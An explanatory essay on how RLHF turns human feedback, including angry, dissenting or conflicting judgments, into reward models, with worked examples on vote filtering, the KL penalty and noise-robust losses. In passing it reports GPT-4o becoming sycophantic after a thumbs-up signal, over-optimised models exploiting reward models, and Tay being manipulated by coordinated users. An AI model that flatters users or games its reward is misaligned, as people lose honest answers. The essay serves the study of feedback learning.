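# Anger, Dissent and Conflict in Value Learning: Signal or Noise?

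## How human feedback becomes a reward, and where anger, dissent and conflict enter

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want or consider important from their choices, ratings, words or reactions, so that an AI system can act on it. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to capture in a written rule. Few people could define a tactful answer precisely enough for a computer to check, but most can pick the more tactful of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for language models, developers train one model on these judgments to score responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

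People's judgments differ, however. Some feedback is angry, some contradicts what most people say, and some comes from people who want incompatible things. A developer can delete such feedback as noise, keep it as information about how people differ, or try to work out the reasons behind it before using it. Researchers have not settled which is right. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers and judged it unclear how to collect and use human feedback well when preferences are highly subjective. Developers now also train models on the judgments of other AI systems and, in mathematics and programming, on automatic checks of correctness. But Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, conclude that subjective tasks still need RLHF, so the question remains.

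### From comparisons to a trained model

In an influential early version from 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of very short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip they preferred. Viewers could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say that they couldn't compare the two, in which case the researchers left the answer out of the data.

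Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, with a team of about 40 contractors. Their procedure became the standard one. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, with one response preferred to the other, and used the pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, the language model generated responses to further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make higher-scoring responses more likely.

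In this last stage, the researchers subtracted more from the model's reward the further its probabilities moved from those of the starting model. They added this penalty because a reward model only approximates what people think, and it is least reliable on text unlike the text it learned from. Liu and colleagues describe how, when training goes too far, responses become repetitive, wordy or exaggerated in style, and score well even though people judge them poorly. A number, usually written β (beta), sets the strength of the penalty, and it matters a great deal to anyone in a minority.

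We can follow a single disagreement through all these stages. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from real annotations in which a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. Response A tells the user that physical discipline is not acceptable, while Response B lists some ways of doing it. Suppose that seven of ten annotators (people who rate or compare responses) prefer A and three prefer B.

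### Anger, dissent and conflict

Anger is an emotional reaction to a perceived wrong or obstruction, and people show it in words, ratings or conduct. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives a mild example in which a user asks whether water is wet and demands a YES or NO. The model answers in a sentence, and the user complains that they asked for only YES or NO.

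Dissent is a judgment that differs from the majority's, whatever its tone. The three annotators who chose B are dissenters, even if they only clicked a button.

Conflict occurs when people's judgments or aims cannot all be satisfied at once. Zhang and colleagues also discuss a prompt in which a user asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response is a refusal, and the other offers help. If some people want a refusal and others want help, no single reply will satisfy everyone.

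A heated argument usually contains anger, dissent and conflict, so they are easy to confuse, but they can occur separately. The user who wanted YES or NO was irritated but almost certainly in the majority, since few people would defend an answer that ignores a plain instruction. The three annotators who voted for B may have been calm. Dissent need not involve conflict either. An annotator who chose B after misreading it, for example, would withdraw the vote once someone pointed out the mistake.

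Conflict can occur without a dissenter, as when annotators split five to five and there is no majority to depart from. A single annotator can also face a conflict between aims. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues wanted contractors to prioritize helpfulness while producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A contractor could therefore rank the same two responses in opposite orders without changing any opinion.

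Annotators' comparisons capture dissent and conflict but very little anger. An annotator infuriated by response B and one who finds it slightly worse than response A both record "A over B". Dissent is common in such data but often invisible. The contractors who compared responses for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues, who trained InstructGPT, showed most comparisons to only one contractor, so nobody can tell whether that contractor's vote was typical.

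Anger enters mainly through live users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal. The model became so eager to please that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

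Other signals are less explicit, such as copying, liking or sharing a response. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats copying as the result of two events, the user liking the response and bothering to act. Someone who liked the response but did nothing leaves the same record as someone who disliked it. Complaints presumably have the same weakness, since an annoyed user may close the window without complaining.

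Kleine Buening and colleagues use the irritated user's written complaint itself to train the language model, without a reward model. They give the complaint to the model as a hint and compute how much more or less likely each word of the original answer becomes with it. Training then lowers the probability of words that the hint makes less likely, which in the YES-or-NO case would be the padding after YES.

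Live reactions seldom reveal dissent, because each user reacts to a private conversation that nobody else has rated, so there is no majority to compare the reaction with.

Anger, dissent and conflict first enter through the training text. Before contractors ranked any responses, GPT-3 learned from a broad range of internet text that includes quarrels, insults and minority opinions. This text doesn't rate particular responses, but it shapes the starting model, making some responses more likely than others before human feedback has any effect.

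### One score for everybody

To turn votes into scores, developers mostly rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) still calls it the dominant approach. Each response gets a score, r, and the Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

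P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher and 95% if A scores 3 points higher. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding a hundred points to both scores doesn't change it. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that a person prefers A.

The formula assumes that each response has one score, which every annotator shares. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the conditions this involves: preferences are never circular, a single number captures everything that matters about a response, and it makes no difference who is judging. It also warns that real data often violate these conditions. If seven annotators choose A and three choose B, the standard interpretation is that A has the higher score and that the three chose B because human choice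 is partly random.

Two quite different crowds can produce the same votes. In one, ten people all waver, and each would pick A seven times in ten. In the other, seven people would always pick A and three would always pick B. Both crowds yield 70% for A and therefore the same gap between the fitted scores, so the scores cannot show whether the three votes for B were mistakes or firm preferences. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the probability in the second way, with the randomness coming from which person the researchers ask. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the broader point that the Bradley-Terry model does not solve the problem of combining different people's preferences or make the feedback representative.

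Some versions of the formula treat part of the disagreement as error. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The seven-to-three vote then implies a gap of about 0.96, instead of the 0.85 given by the plain formula, because the new formula treats some of the votes for B as accidents. Liu and colleagues describe another common variant, which gives each annotator a reliability score and multiplies the gap by it. Annotators who consistently side with the minority tend to get low scores, whether they are careless or disagree on principle.

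### Seven votes against three

Fitting the reward model means choosing the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. In the pet example, the seven votes for A push the gap wider and the three votes for B push it narrower. They balance at a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85, where the formula gives exactly 70%, so at this stage the scores fully reflect the dissenting votes.

Many datasets keep only a majority label for each item, which is the most common answer. The ten votes in the pet example are then recorded only as "A beat B". A gap of 3 gives this result a probability of 95%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Widening the gap always improves the fit, so the gap has no best value.

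In practice regularisation stops the growth. Regularisation is any method that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely, such as a penalty on large values. Suppose the developer adds to the average error per label a penalty of 0.005 times the square of the gap. Training on the majority label alone then gives a gap of about 3.4, which corresponds to 97% support for A. When the model is trained on all ten votes, the same penalty only lowers the gap from 0.85 to 0.81. Once only the majority label remains, the size of the gap depends on the developer's penalty and no longer on the annotators, so a vote of six to four would give the same 3.4 as a vote of ten to nothing.

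A real reward model scores many responses with one network and cannot set each gap freely, so the effect is milder but still present. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on either majority labels or every vote, then measured the average probability each model gave to the response it favoured. On MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, the average was 76% with majority labels and 65% with every vote. On HelpSteer2, which has three to five, the averages were 73% and 69%.

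Small samples can also hide dissent, even when no one decides to drop a vote. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% when only a few people have judged the pair. If 70% of the population prefers A to B, three annotators drawn at random will all choose A about a third of the time.

### What the training step does to the minority

The language model now trains against these scores, with the brake on. Formally, training maximises the average score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. For two responses the best trade-off has a simple form. Shifting a little probability from B to A gains the score gap, and it costs β times the amount by which the log odds of A already exceed their starting value. The shifting pays until gain and cost are equal,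 which happens when:

odds of A over B = starting odds × exp((rA − rB) / β)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, and the gap is the 0.85 that came from counting every vote. With β = 1, the odds are 7 to 3 in favor of A, so the model gives response B three times in ten, matching the annotators. With β = 0.1, the exponent is ten times larger. The odds become (7/3) to the tenth power, about 4,800 to 1, and the model almost never gives response B.

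| Data used for the fit | Score gap | Odds of A over B, β = 1 | Odds of A over B, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten votes | 0.85 | 2.3 to 1 | about 4,800 to 1 |
| Majority label, with the penalty above | 3.4 | 29 to 1 | about 400 trillion to 1 |
| Majority label, no penalty | no limit | B never appears | B never appears |

The smaller β is the realistic one, because developers typically choose values between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which also proved the general result. Dissent can thus vanish from a model's behaviour even when the developer kept every vote and the reward model fitted all of them correctly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) similarly concludes that minority preferences can be lost even when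 the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. It notes that if β were zero, the model would always give the reply preferred by a 51% majority.

Training moves the model towards these odds, but developers often stop before it reaches them. The odds also depend on the scale of the scores, since only the gap divided by β counts. Rescaling the scores before training, as Christiano and colleagues did, therefore changes the effect of a given β.

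The starting odds matter too. If earlier training had left the model favouring B by ten to one, β = 1 would no longer reproduce the vote. B would still make up 81% of replies, even though seven in ten annotators had rejected it. With β = 0.1, A would lead by about 480 to 1. Lowering β therefore shifts replies away from the starting model's preference until nearly all of them follow the majority.

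The mismatch also appears in trained models. Xiao and colleagues measured the distance between a model's probabilities after RLHF and those implied by its reward model. For Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the distance was 2.23 with the standard brake. A brake they designed to make the two match lowered it to 1.57, which is still well short of a match.

Developers should sometimes want this sharpening. Slocum and colleagues observe that when preferences vary because of random error, overweighting the majority corrects for the error, much as a majority vote would. They suspect that noisy data is one reason their own models got worse when pushed too far towards representing preferences in proportion. If the three votes for B were slips, a model that lists ways to hit a pet in three replies out of ten is reproducing its annotators' mistakes, and 4,800 to 1 is much closer to the right ratio.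 But if the three annotators meant what they chose, sharpening has removed their view from the model's replies.

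## The case for filtering hostile and outlying feedback

If the three votes for Response B in the pet example were slips, a developer would do better to catch them before training than to hope that a later stage cancels them out. People who favour filtering think such slips are common. They argue that careless votes waste money, that annotators should apply a rule rather than give their own opinions, that feedback open to anyone attracts sabotage, and that a model should not learn spite from anybody, however sincere. The first two arguments concern outlying votes, which may be calm, and the last two concern hostility, so evidence for one argument doesn't necessarily support the others.

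### The cost of careless votes

Some questions have a right answer, such as which of two summaries contains a factual error. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time, because it fails only when at least two of them are wrong about the same item. If someone who clicks at random replaces one of the three, the vote's accuracy falls to 80%, the same as that of a single reliable annotator, even though the developer has paid for three labels.

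Combining real annotators' answers produces a smaller gain. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), individual annotators agreed with the researchers on 72% of comparisons, and the most common answer among three agreed with them on 77%.

Errors also raise the number of labels a developer needs. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) studied a training method that corrects for errors when a fraction ε of labels records the opposite of the true preference. They proved a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one. The limit is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. Keeping the limit the same therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or about 1.6 times as many if 10% are wrong and more than six times as many if 30% are.

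*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) tested remedies for noisy preference data by simulating errors of several types and rates in summary and dialogue tasks. Performance could be highly sensitive to the error rate, and filtering the data was the most effective remedy. But the researchers introduced the errors themselves, so they didn't have to judge whether an unusual vote was a mistake.

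*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, are noisy. It also notes that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement. Careful people can reasonably differ over an ambiguous prompt, so some of that 39% may be dissent. Another reason for caution about filtering is that it did not help when researchers on the summarisation project tried leaving out annotators with poor agreement rates.

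### Annotators who apply a rule

Developers often do not want an annotator's opinion. A social media moderator may find a post harmless but should still mark it as forbidden if company policy forbids it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply the one belief set out in the guidelines. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask annotators for their own views, as in a survey.

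In descriptive annotation, an outlying vote may reflect a genuine belief or a slip, and the researcher cannot easily tell which. In prescriptive annotation, the same vote means that either the annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate.

To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

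| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
| A question about meeting the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Asking people to be objective did not improve agreement without the detailed guidelines. The effect of the guidelines is encouraging for those who favour filtering, because most of the disagreement disappeared without removing any annotators, and what remained looks more like error. But the guidelines presumably did not change people's beliefs, so the second group probably differed about hatefulness as much as the first, even though their labels no longer showed it.

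One such public standard is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, including how they should settle conflicts between goals. OpenAI trains its models to follow it. When OpenAI first published the document, in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), it intended the document to guide the researchers and AI trainers who work on RLHF. If a trainer's job is to apply such a document, a rating that contradicts it is a mistake, whatever the trainer privately thinks.

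A written rule also gives outsiders much more to dispute than a majority vote among anonymous contractors does. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company wants users, researchers and policymakers to be able to read what it intends. Röttger and colleagues count this openness as an advantage of the prescriptive approach.

In practice, guidelines mix the two approaches. Ouyang and colleagues gave the contractors who evaluated InstructGPT a fairly exact rule: rank the more truthful and harmless response higher, unless the other was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical advice. For borderline cases, they told contractors to choose the response they would rather receive from a customer assistant, so two people could both follow the instructions and choose differently.

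### Sabotage and spite

Averaging removes only independent errors. When people agree beforehand to vote the same way, their votes do not cancel each other out, and collecting more data does not reduce their effect on the average if their share of the votes stays the same.

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and designed to learn from its conversations there. Some users sent it racist and sexist messages, and Tay began posting similar ones. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". The episode shows how quickly hostile users can exploit a system that accepts public input. It is weaker evidence about training than its fame suggests, because users produced many of the offensive tweets by telling the bot to repeat their words, and the public does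 not know whether Microsoft built in that ability or Tay learned it.

The damage from deliberately false preference labels would be less visible, because they would shift the reward model's scores and, through them, the replies that everyone receives. The risk is relatively small for a company that pays 40 contractors it has tested, and larger for one that trains on clicks from the public, as OpenAI did in 2025. This is a good reason to have some defence, but it doesn't yet justify any particular filter, since a filter may also exclude sincere dissenters.

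Spiteful feedback can be a problem even when nobody lies or makes a mistake, because some people sincerely prefer the reply that humiliates someone. A reward model that gives each response a single score can't record that this preference is one person's grudge, and a higher score for a cruel reply to one prompt may raise the scores of cruel replies to others. A popular model's replies also reach millions of people, far more than a spiteful person could. On this view, discarding some legitimate angry votes only slightly reduces accuracy, whereas a model that had learned to favor making people worse off could be dangerous. This precautionary argument depends on how likely such learning is, and it leaves open whether a sincere wish to harm deserves any weight in principle.

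### What developers remove

OpenAI screened InstructGPT's contractors before they produced any training data. Ouyang and colleagues labelled texts for sensitive content, meaning anything likely to arouse strong negative feelings, and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. They did the same with rankings of model responses. They also graded candidates' written answers to delicate prompts, and asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech. They made the final choice subjectively, with soft cutoffs of 75% for agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers.

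The agreement cutoff was demanding. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers in the earlier summarisation work agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons. The tasks differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a researcher might well have fallen below the cutoff if scored against a colleague's labels. Agreement nevertheless became a normal way to choose annotators. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement with other annotators and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria.

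For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia filtered individual ratings as well as raters. At least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators rated the response, and Nvidia kept only the three ratings closest to each other. For example, if the first three annotators give 4, 3 and 0 and the next two give 4 and 1, the dataset keeps 4, 4 and 3. This raises the average from 2.4 to 3.7 and makes it look as if everyone liked the response.

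The company that supplied the annotators also removed work by people it didn't trust or who consistently disagreed with others. The researchers then dropped the samples in which the remaining ratings differed by more than 2 points, about 10% of the total. In total, they and the supplier excluded roughly half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Clearer guidelines explain some of this increase, but deleting ratings that disagree raises agreement whatever the ratings mean. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that some differences came from individual preference, and chose the 2-point threshold as a compromise between keeping data and removing noise.

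The resulting reward model, Llama 3 70B trained on HelpSteer2, picked the better response 88.8% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test at the time. The same model trained on the older HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response, scored 66.1%. HelpSteer2 also had stronger responses and a better rating procedure, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from filtering.

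For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia kept the same method but raised its requirements for annotators, who now needed a relevant degree to annotate science questions and experience as software engineers to annotate code. The team again dropped samples with large disagreements, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important. The filter doesn't distinguish between these very different explanations. The team also removed tasks containing profanity, harmful content or stereotypes. Because the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, this step may have removed some prompts from users who were only swearing at a bad answer.

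*HPSv3* (2025) describes a model that scores images by how much people are likely to prefer them. Its annotators had to match at least 16 of 20 judgments in a test set labelled by professional artists. The researchers kept the main task descriptive, with no fixed standard, because they recognised that taste is subjective, but they trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. Röttger and colleagues warn against leaving it unsettled whether the data should record a range of beliefs or apply one belief consistently, because the result may do neither.

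### A loss that expects mistakes

A developer can also keep every vote but treat each one as slightly less reliable during training. Training reduces a number called the loss. If p is the model's probability that a person prefers A to B, the ordinary loss for a recorded vote for A is −log p. This loss reaches zero only when p reaches 1, which is why the score gap kept widening when only a majority label remained.

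Now assume that a fraction ε of the labels came out flipped. A recorded vote for A might then really have been a vote for B, so the new loss counts it partly as each, with weights of 1 − ε and ε:

loss = −(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p)

This loss is smallest when p = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, a lone majority label pushes p no higher than 90%, which corresponds to a score gap of about 2.2. Developers have used the formula for reward models and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

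Chowdhury and colleagues object that this weighting biases the result, because it pulls every estimate towards an even split. Their version subtracts the second term and rescales:

loss = [−(1 − ε) log p + ε log(1 − p)] / (1 − 2ε)

If the flips are random, this loss on average equals the loss on the true labels. In their experiments with artificially flipped labels, it performed better than ordinary DPO and the weighted loss.

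The two formulas treat a sincere minority in opposite ways. Suppose that the vote of seven to three contains no mistakes at all. The table shows the support for A that a model would learn from it:

| Assumed ε | Weighted loss | Chowdhury and colleagues' loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 100% |

The weighted loss overstates the minority's share of the votes, which gives the minority some protection later. With ε = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the language model would favour A by about 25 to 1, compared with 4,800 to 1 under the ordinary loss. The other formula understates that share. At ε = 0.3 it treats all three votes for B as flips, so the model becomes certain of A.

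Much therefore depends on ε, which developers rarely know. Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on data held back from training. If the held-back data contain the same dissenters, developers cannot tell from this test whether the dissenters meant what they chose.

Both formulas also assume that flips are equally likely everywhere. *CleanRM* (2026) lets the error rate vary between samples, and its reward models were more accurate than those from competing methods. A varying error rate is a more realistic model of carelessness, but a method that infers errors from disagreement will find the most errors on the most contested questions. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) treats social biases, along with cognitive errors, as distortions of people's unbiased preferences. Someone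 then has to decide which preferences are biases, and they can't do that with statistics alone.

### When no answer is correct

The main objection to filtering is that agreement with the majority measures accuracy only if there is a correct answer. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that their comparisons had no unambiguous correct answer, especially when two responses were similar. If 70% of a population likes A better, a majority vote among three randomly chosen people favours A 78% of the time, and a vote among 25 favours it 98% of the time. The larger vote more reliably shows what most people like, but it does not make the other 30% wrong. Zhang and colleagues examined annotations that included the samples Nvidia had excluded from HelpSteer2, and attributed most of the disagreements to individual preference.

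Pushing annotators to agree can make labels worse. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount how researchers sorted television programmes by how violent they were and concentrated on getting annotators to agree. The annotators agreed, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll would remove disagreement from tasks such as counting how often a name appears, and preserve it where people must draw on their own beliefs, as in identifying sexist language. They add that even subjective tasks contain some error from tiredness or confusing instructions.

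Defenders of filtering can accept most of this and still argue that a deployed model needs one policy. When someone asks how to hit a pet, the model has to either list some ways or decline, and a model that listed them in three conversations out of ten would satisfy hardly anyone. Röttger and colleagues also accept that one specified behaviour may be desirable in practice, even when several would be reasonable.

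This reply defends written rules well but majority filters less well. Zhang and colleagues observe that developers who worry about diverging preferences often adopt a single policy, such as refusing whenever any users think the model should refuse. That policy is consistent, but it lets a small minority decide, and filtering out minority votes would never lead a developer to it. Liu and colleagues argue that the central problem is choosing what to estimate, which might be an average preference, the preference of a particular group or a compromise that holds up across groups. Removing dissenting votes before making that choice settles much of it in advance.

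## The case for keeping dissent as information about different people's values

For decades, computer scientists treated disagreement between annotators as a defect in the data. Critics first argued that disagreement shows which questions are unclear. More recently, some have argued that the people who disagree deserve to be heard. Nearly all the critics' evidence concerns dissent, and most of it comes from people calmly labelling text, so it is of little help in deciding whether to keep angry feedback.

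### From one correct label to an end in itself

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued against the idea that every example has one correct label. They asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two terms. The workers all agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They split over a sentence about how people used DDT to control the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War. A careful reader can infer from the shortage that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't state it. Aroyo and Welty concluded that "disagreement is not noise but signal". The split shows that the DDT sentence is unclear, which a single label would hide.

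They were also sceptical of detailed guidelines, which people who favour filtering tend to like. One set told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change, so those who followed it had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington, even though the sentence was about her going elsewhere to get away from the city. Even when guidelines raise agreement, as they did in the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, they may not improve the labels.

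Aroyo and Welty did not keep all dissent, however. They first set aside the least clear sentences, so that workers were not penalised for happening to get many of them. They then labelled workers as low quality if they consistently disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other worker. This rule spares a minority whose members agree with each other, but it cannot distinguish a sincere person who is alone in their views from a careless one.

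Ten years later, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) went further. *Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself. The paper describes how researchers first discarded variation between annotators as noise, then used it as a signal to improve their models. It argues that they should now preserve this variation for its own sake, because it reflects the variety of human values. This applies only to legitimate disagreement, not to errors such as misreading the instructions. In one example of legitimate disagreement, two annotators compare answers to the question of whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One prefers a firm no, and the other prefers an answer that calls the question open.

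Xu and colleagues make an argument but report no new experiments, and they acknowledge that separating error from legitimate variation remains difficult. Still, their general outlook is no longer unusual. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published at seven leading venues between 2020 and 2025, and they describe the pursuit of a single ground truth as a "consensus trap".

### Better predictions and fair representation

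The case for keeping dissent combines two claims. The first, which researchers can test, is that dissent helps a model predict what people will think. The second is a moral claim that dissenters are owed some influence over a system that affects them. This could be true even if their votes didn't improve the model's predictions.

Some evidence supports the first claim. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each annotator would rate the toxicity of online comments from 0 to 4. They then predicted the average rating of a specific group of ten annotators by averaging the model's predictions for its members. These group predictions were off by 0.27 points on average, compared with 0.41 for a standard model trained on combined ratings. Much of this advantage came from knowing which ten people were judging, so it would presumably shrink when predicting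 the average rating of a large population.

Predicting the minority's answer accurately doesn't guarantee that it will influence the language model's replies, because the later training step can still remove it almost entirely. A developer who accepts the second claim therefore has to record the minority's view and also decide how much it should count. Few people would give every view equal weight, and whether a sincere wish to harm others should count at all is a separate moral question.

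The most obvious practical objection to keeping dissent is cost. Aroyo and Welty found that the pattern of answers in their task became stable only at about 15 workers per sentence, whereas developers commonly pay for one. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) considered it prohibitively expensive to label existing datasets again, so in *Beyond the Binary* they asked a language model, Llama 3 70B, to judge each pair of responses ten times. They trained a reward model to score the two responses further apart when the ten simulated votes were closer to unanimous. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and people's estimates of what the public would prefer rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several good answers, and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with a single correct answer.

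The test used only 150 pairs and three human annotators. Padmakumar and colleagues also warn that simulated votes may misrepresent real populations. Even accurate simulated votes would serve only the first claim, because simulating a dissenter doesn't give a real one a say. Developers could serve both claims more cheaply by keeping the individual votes they have already paid for. Nvidia, for example, originally published only average scores for HelpSteer2 and later released the individual annotations.

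Forced choices can also make people look more divided than they are. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts about local issues. Three participants saw each prompt and could accept any number of its three answers. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers each had approval from two or more participants. The paper gives the date of Malaysia's independence as an example. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined, so people can reasonably accept either year.

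Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority approval, which is close to the observed 79%. The reasons participants wrote down are therefore better evidence than the 79% that they were applying coherent local perspectives. The study is also somewhat reassuring for a developer who has to pick one answer, because many people who would have voted for another answer may find the winning one acceptable.

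### What pooled comparisons measure

If a developer keeps every vote and pools them all to train one reward model, the response with the highest score is often not the one that benefits people most on average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They studied hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is judging. If annotators compare all pairs of responses equally often, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks the responses by their Borda count, which is how often a response beats the alternatives, on average.

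A Borda count ignores how much people care. Suppose that 100 people judge two responses, and that we somehow know how much each response is worth to them:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 people | 1 | 0 |
| 30 people | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 0.7 | 3.0 |

B is better by 2.3 units on average, but A gets 70% of the votes. The reward model therefore gives A the higher score, and training pushes the language model towards A.

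Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help. If B were worth only 1 unit to the 30 people instead of 10, they would vote exactly the same way, but A would be better on average, by 0.4 units. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone.

They give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. If the company trains the chatbot on its users' votes, it will mention the grant less often. This would be slightly more convenient for most users but could be disastrous for those who need the grant to afford college.

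Pooling people's judgments works well if their disagreement is only random error. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, scores rank responses by average benefit if the variation is independent and has the same distribution for every response. Pooling becomes dangerous when an identifiable group has much more at stake than everyone else.

Whether developers should aim for average benefit is debatable. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. People would also have a reason to exaggerate if a developer asked them how much they cared. Counting every vote equally avoids both problems, and many people consider it fair.

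But a Borda count does not reliably give the majority what it wants either. Suppose 60 people rank three responses A, B, C and 40 people rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, so A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, which averages 70%, so the reward model ranks B first. If the 60 people falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40% and A would come first. Annotators can therefore gain by misreporting their preferences, even when their aims are decent.

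### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a distributional reward model, which predicts a spread of scores for each response. In one version, the model predicts a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which describe a bell curve of the scores that different people might give. The probability that a randomly chosen person prefers A is then:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

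Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. An ordinary reward model can represent a divided vote only by moving the two scores closer together. This one can also widen the spread, so a response can have a high average and still be marked as controversial.

To test the idea, the researchers used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. They didn't tell the reward model which standard applied to which pair. They then gave it pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time.

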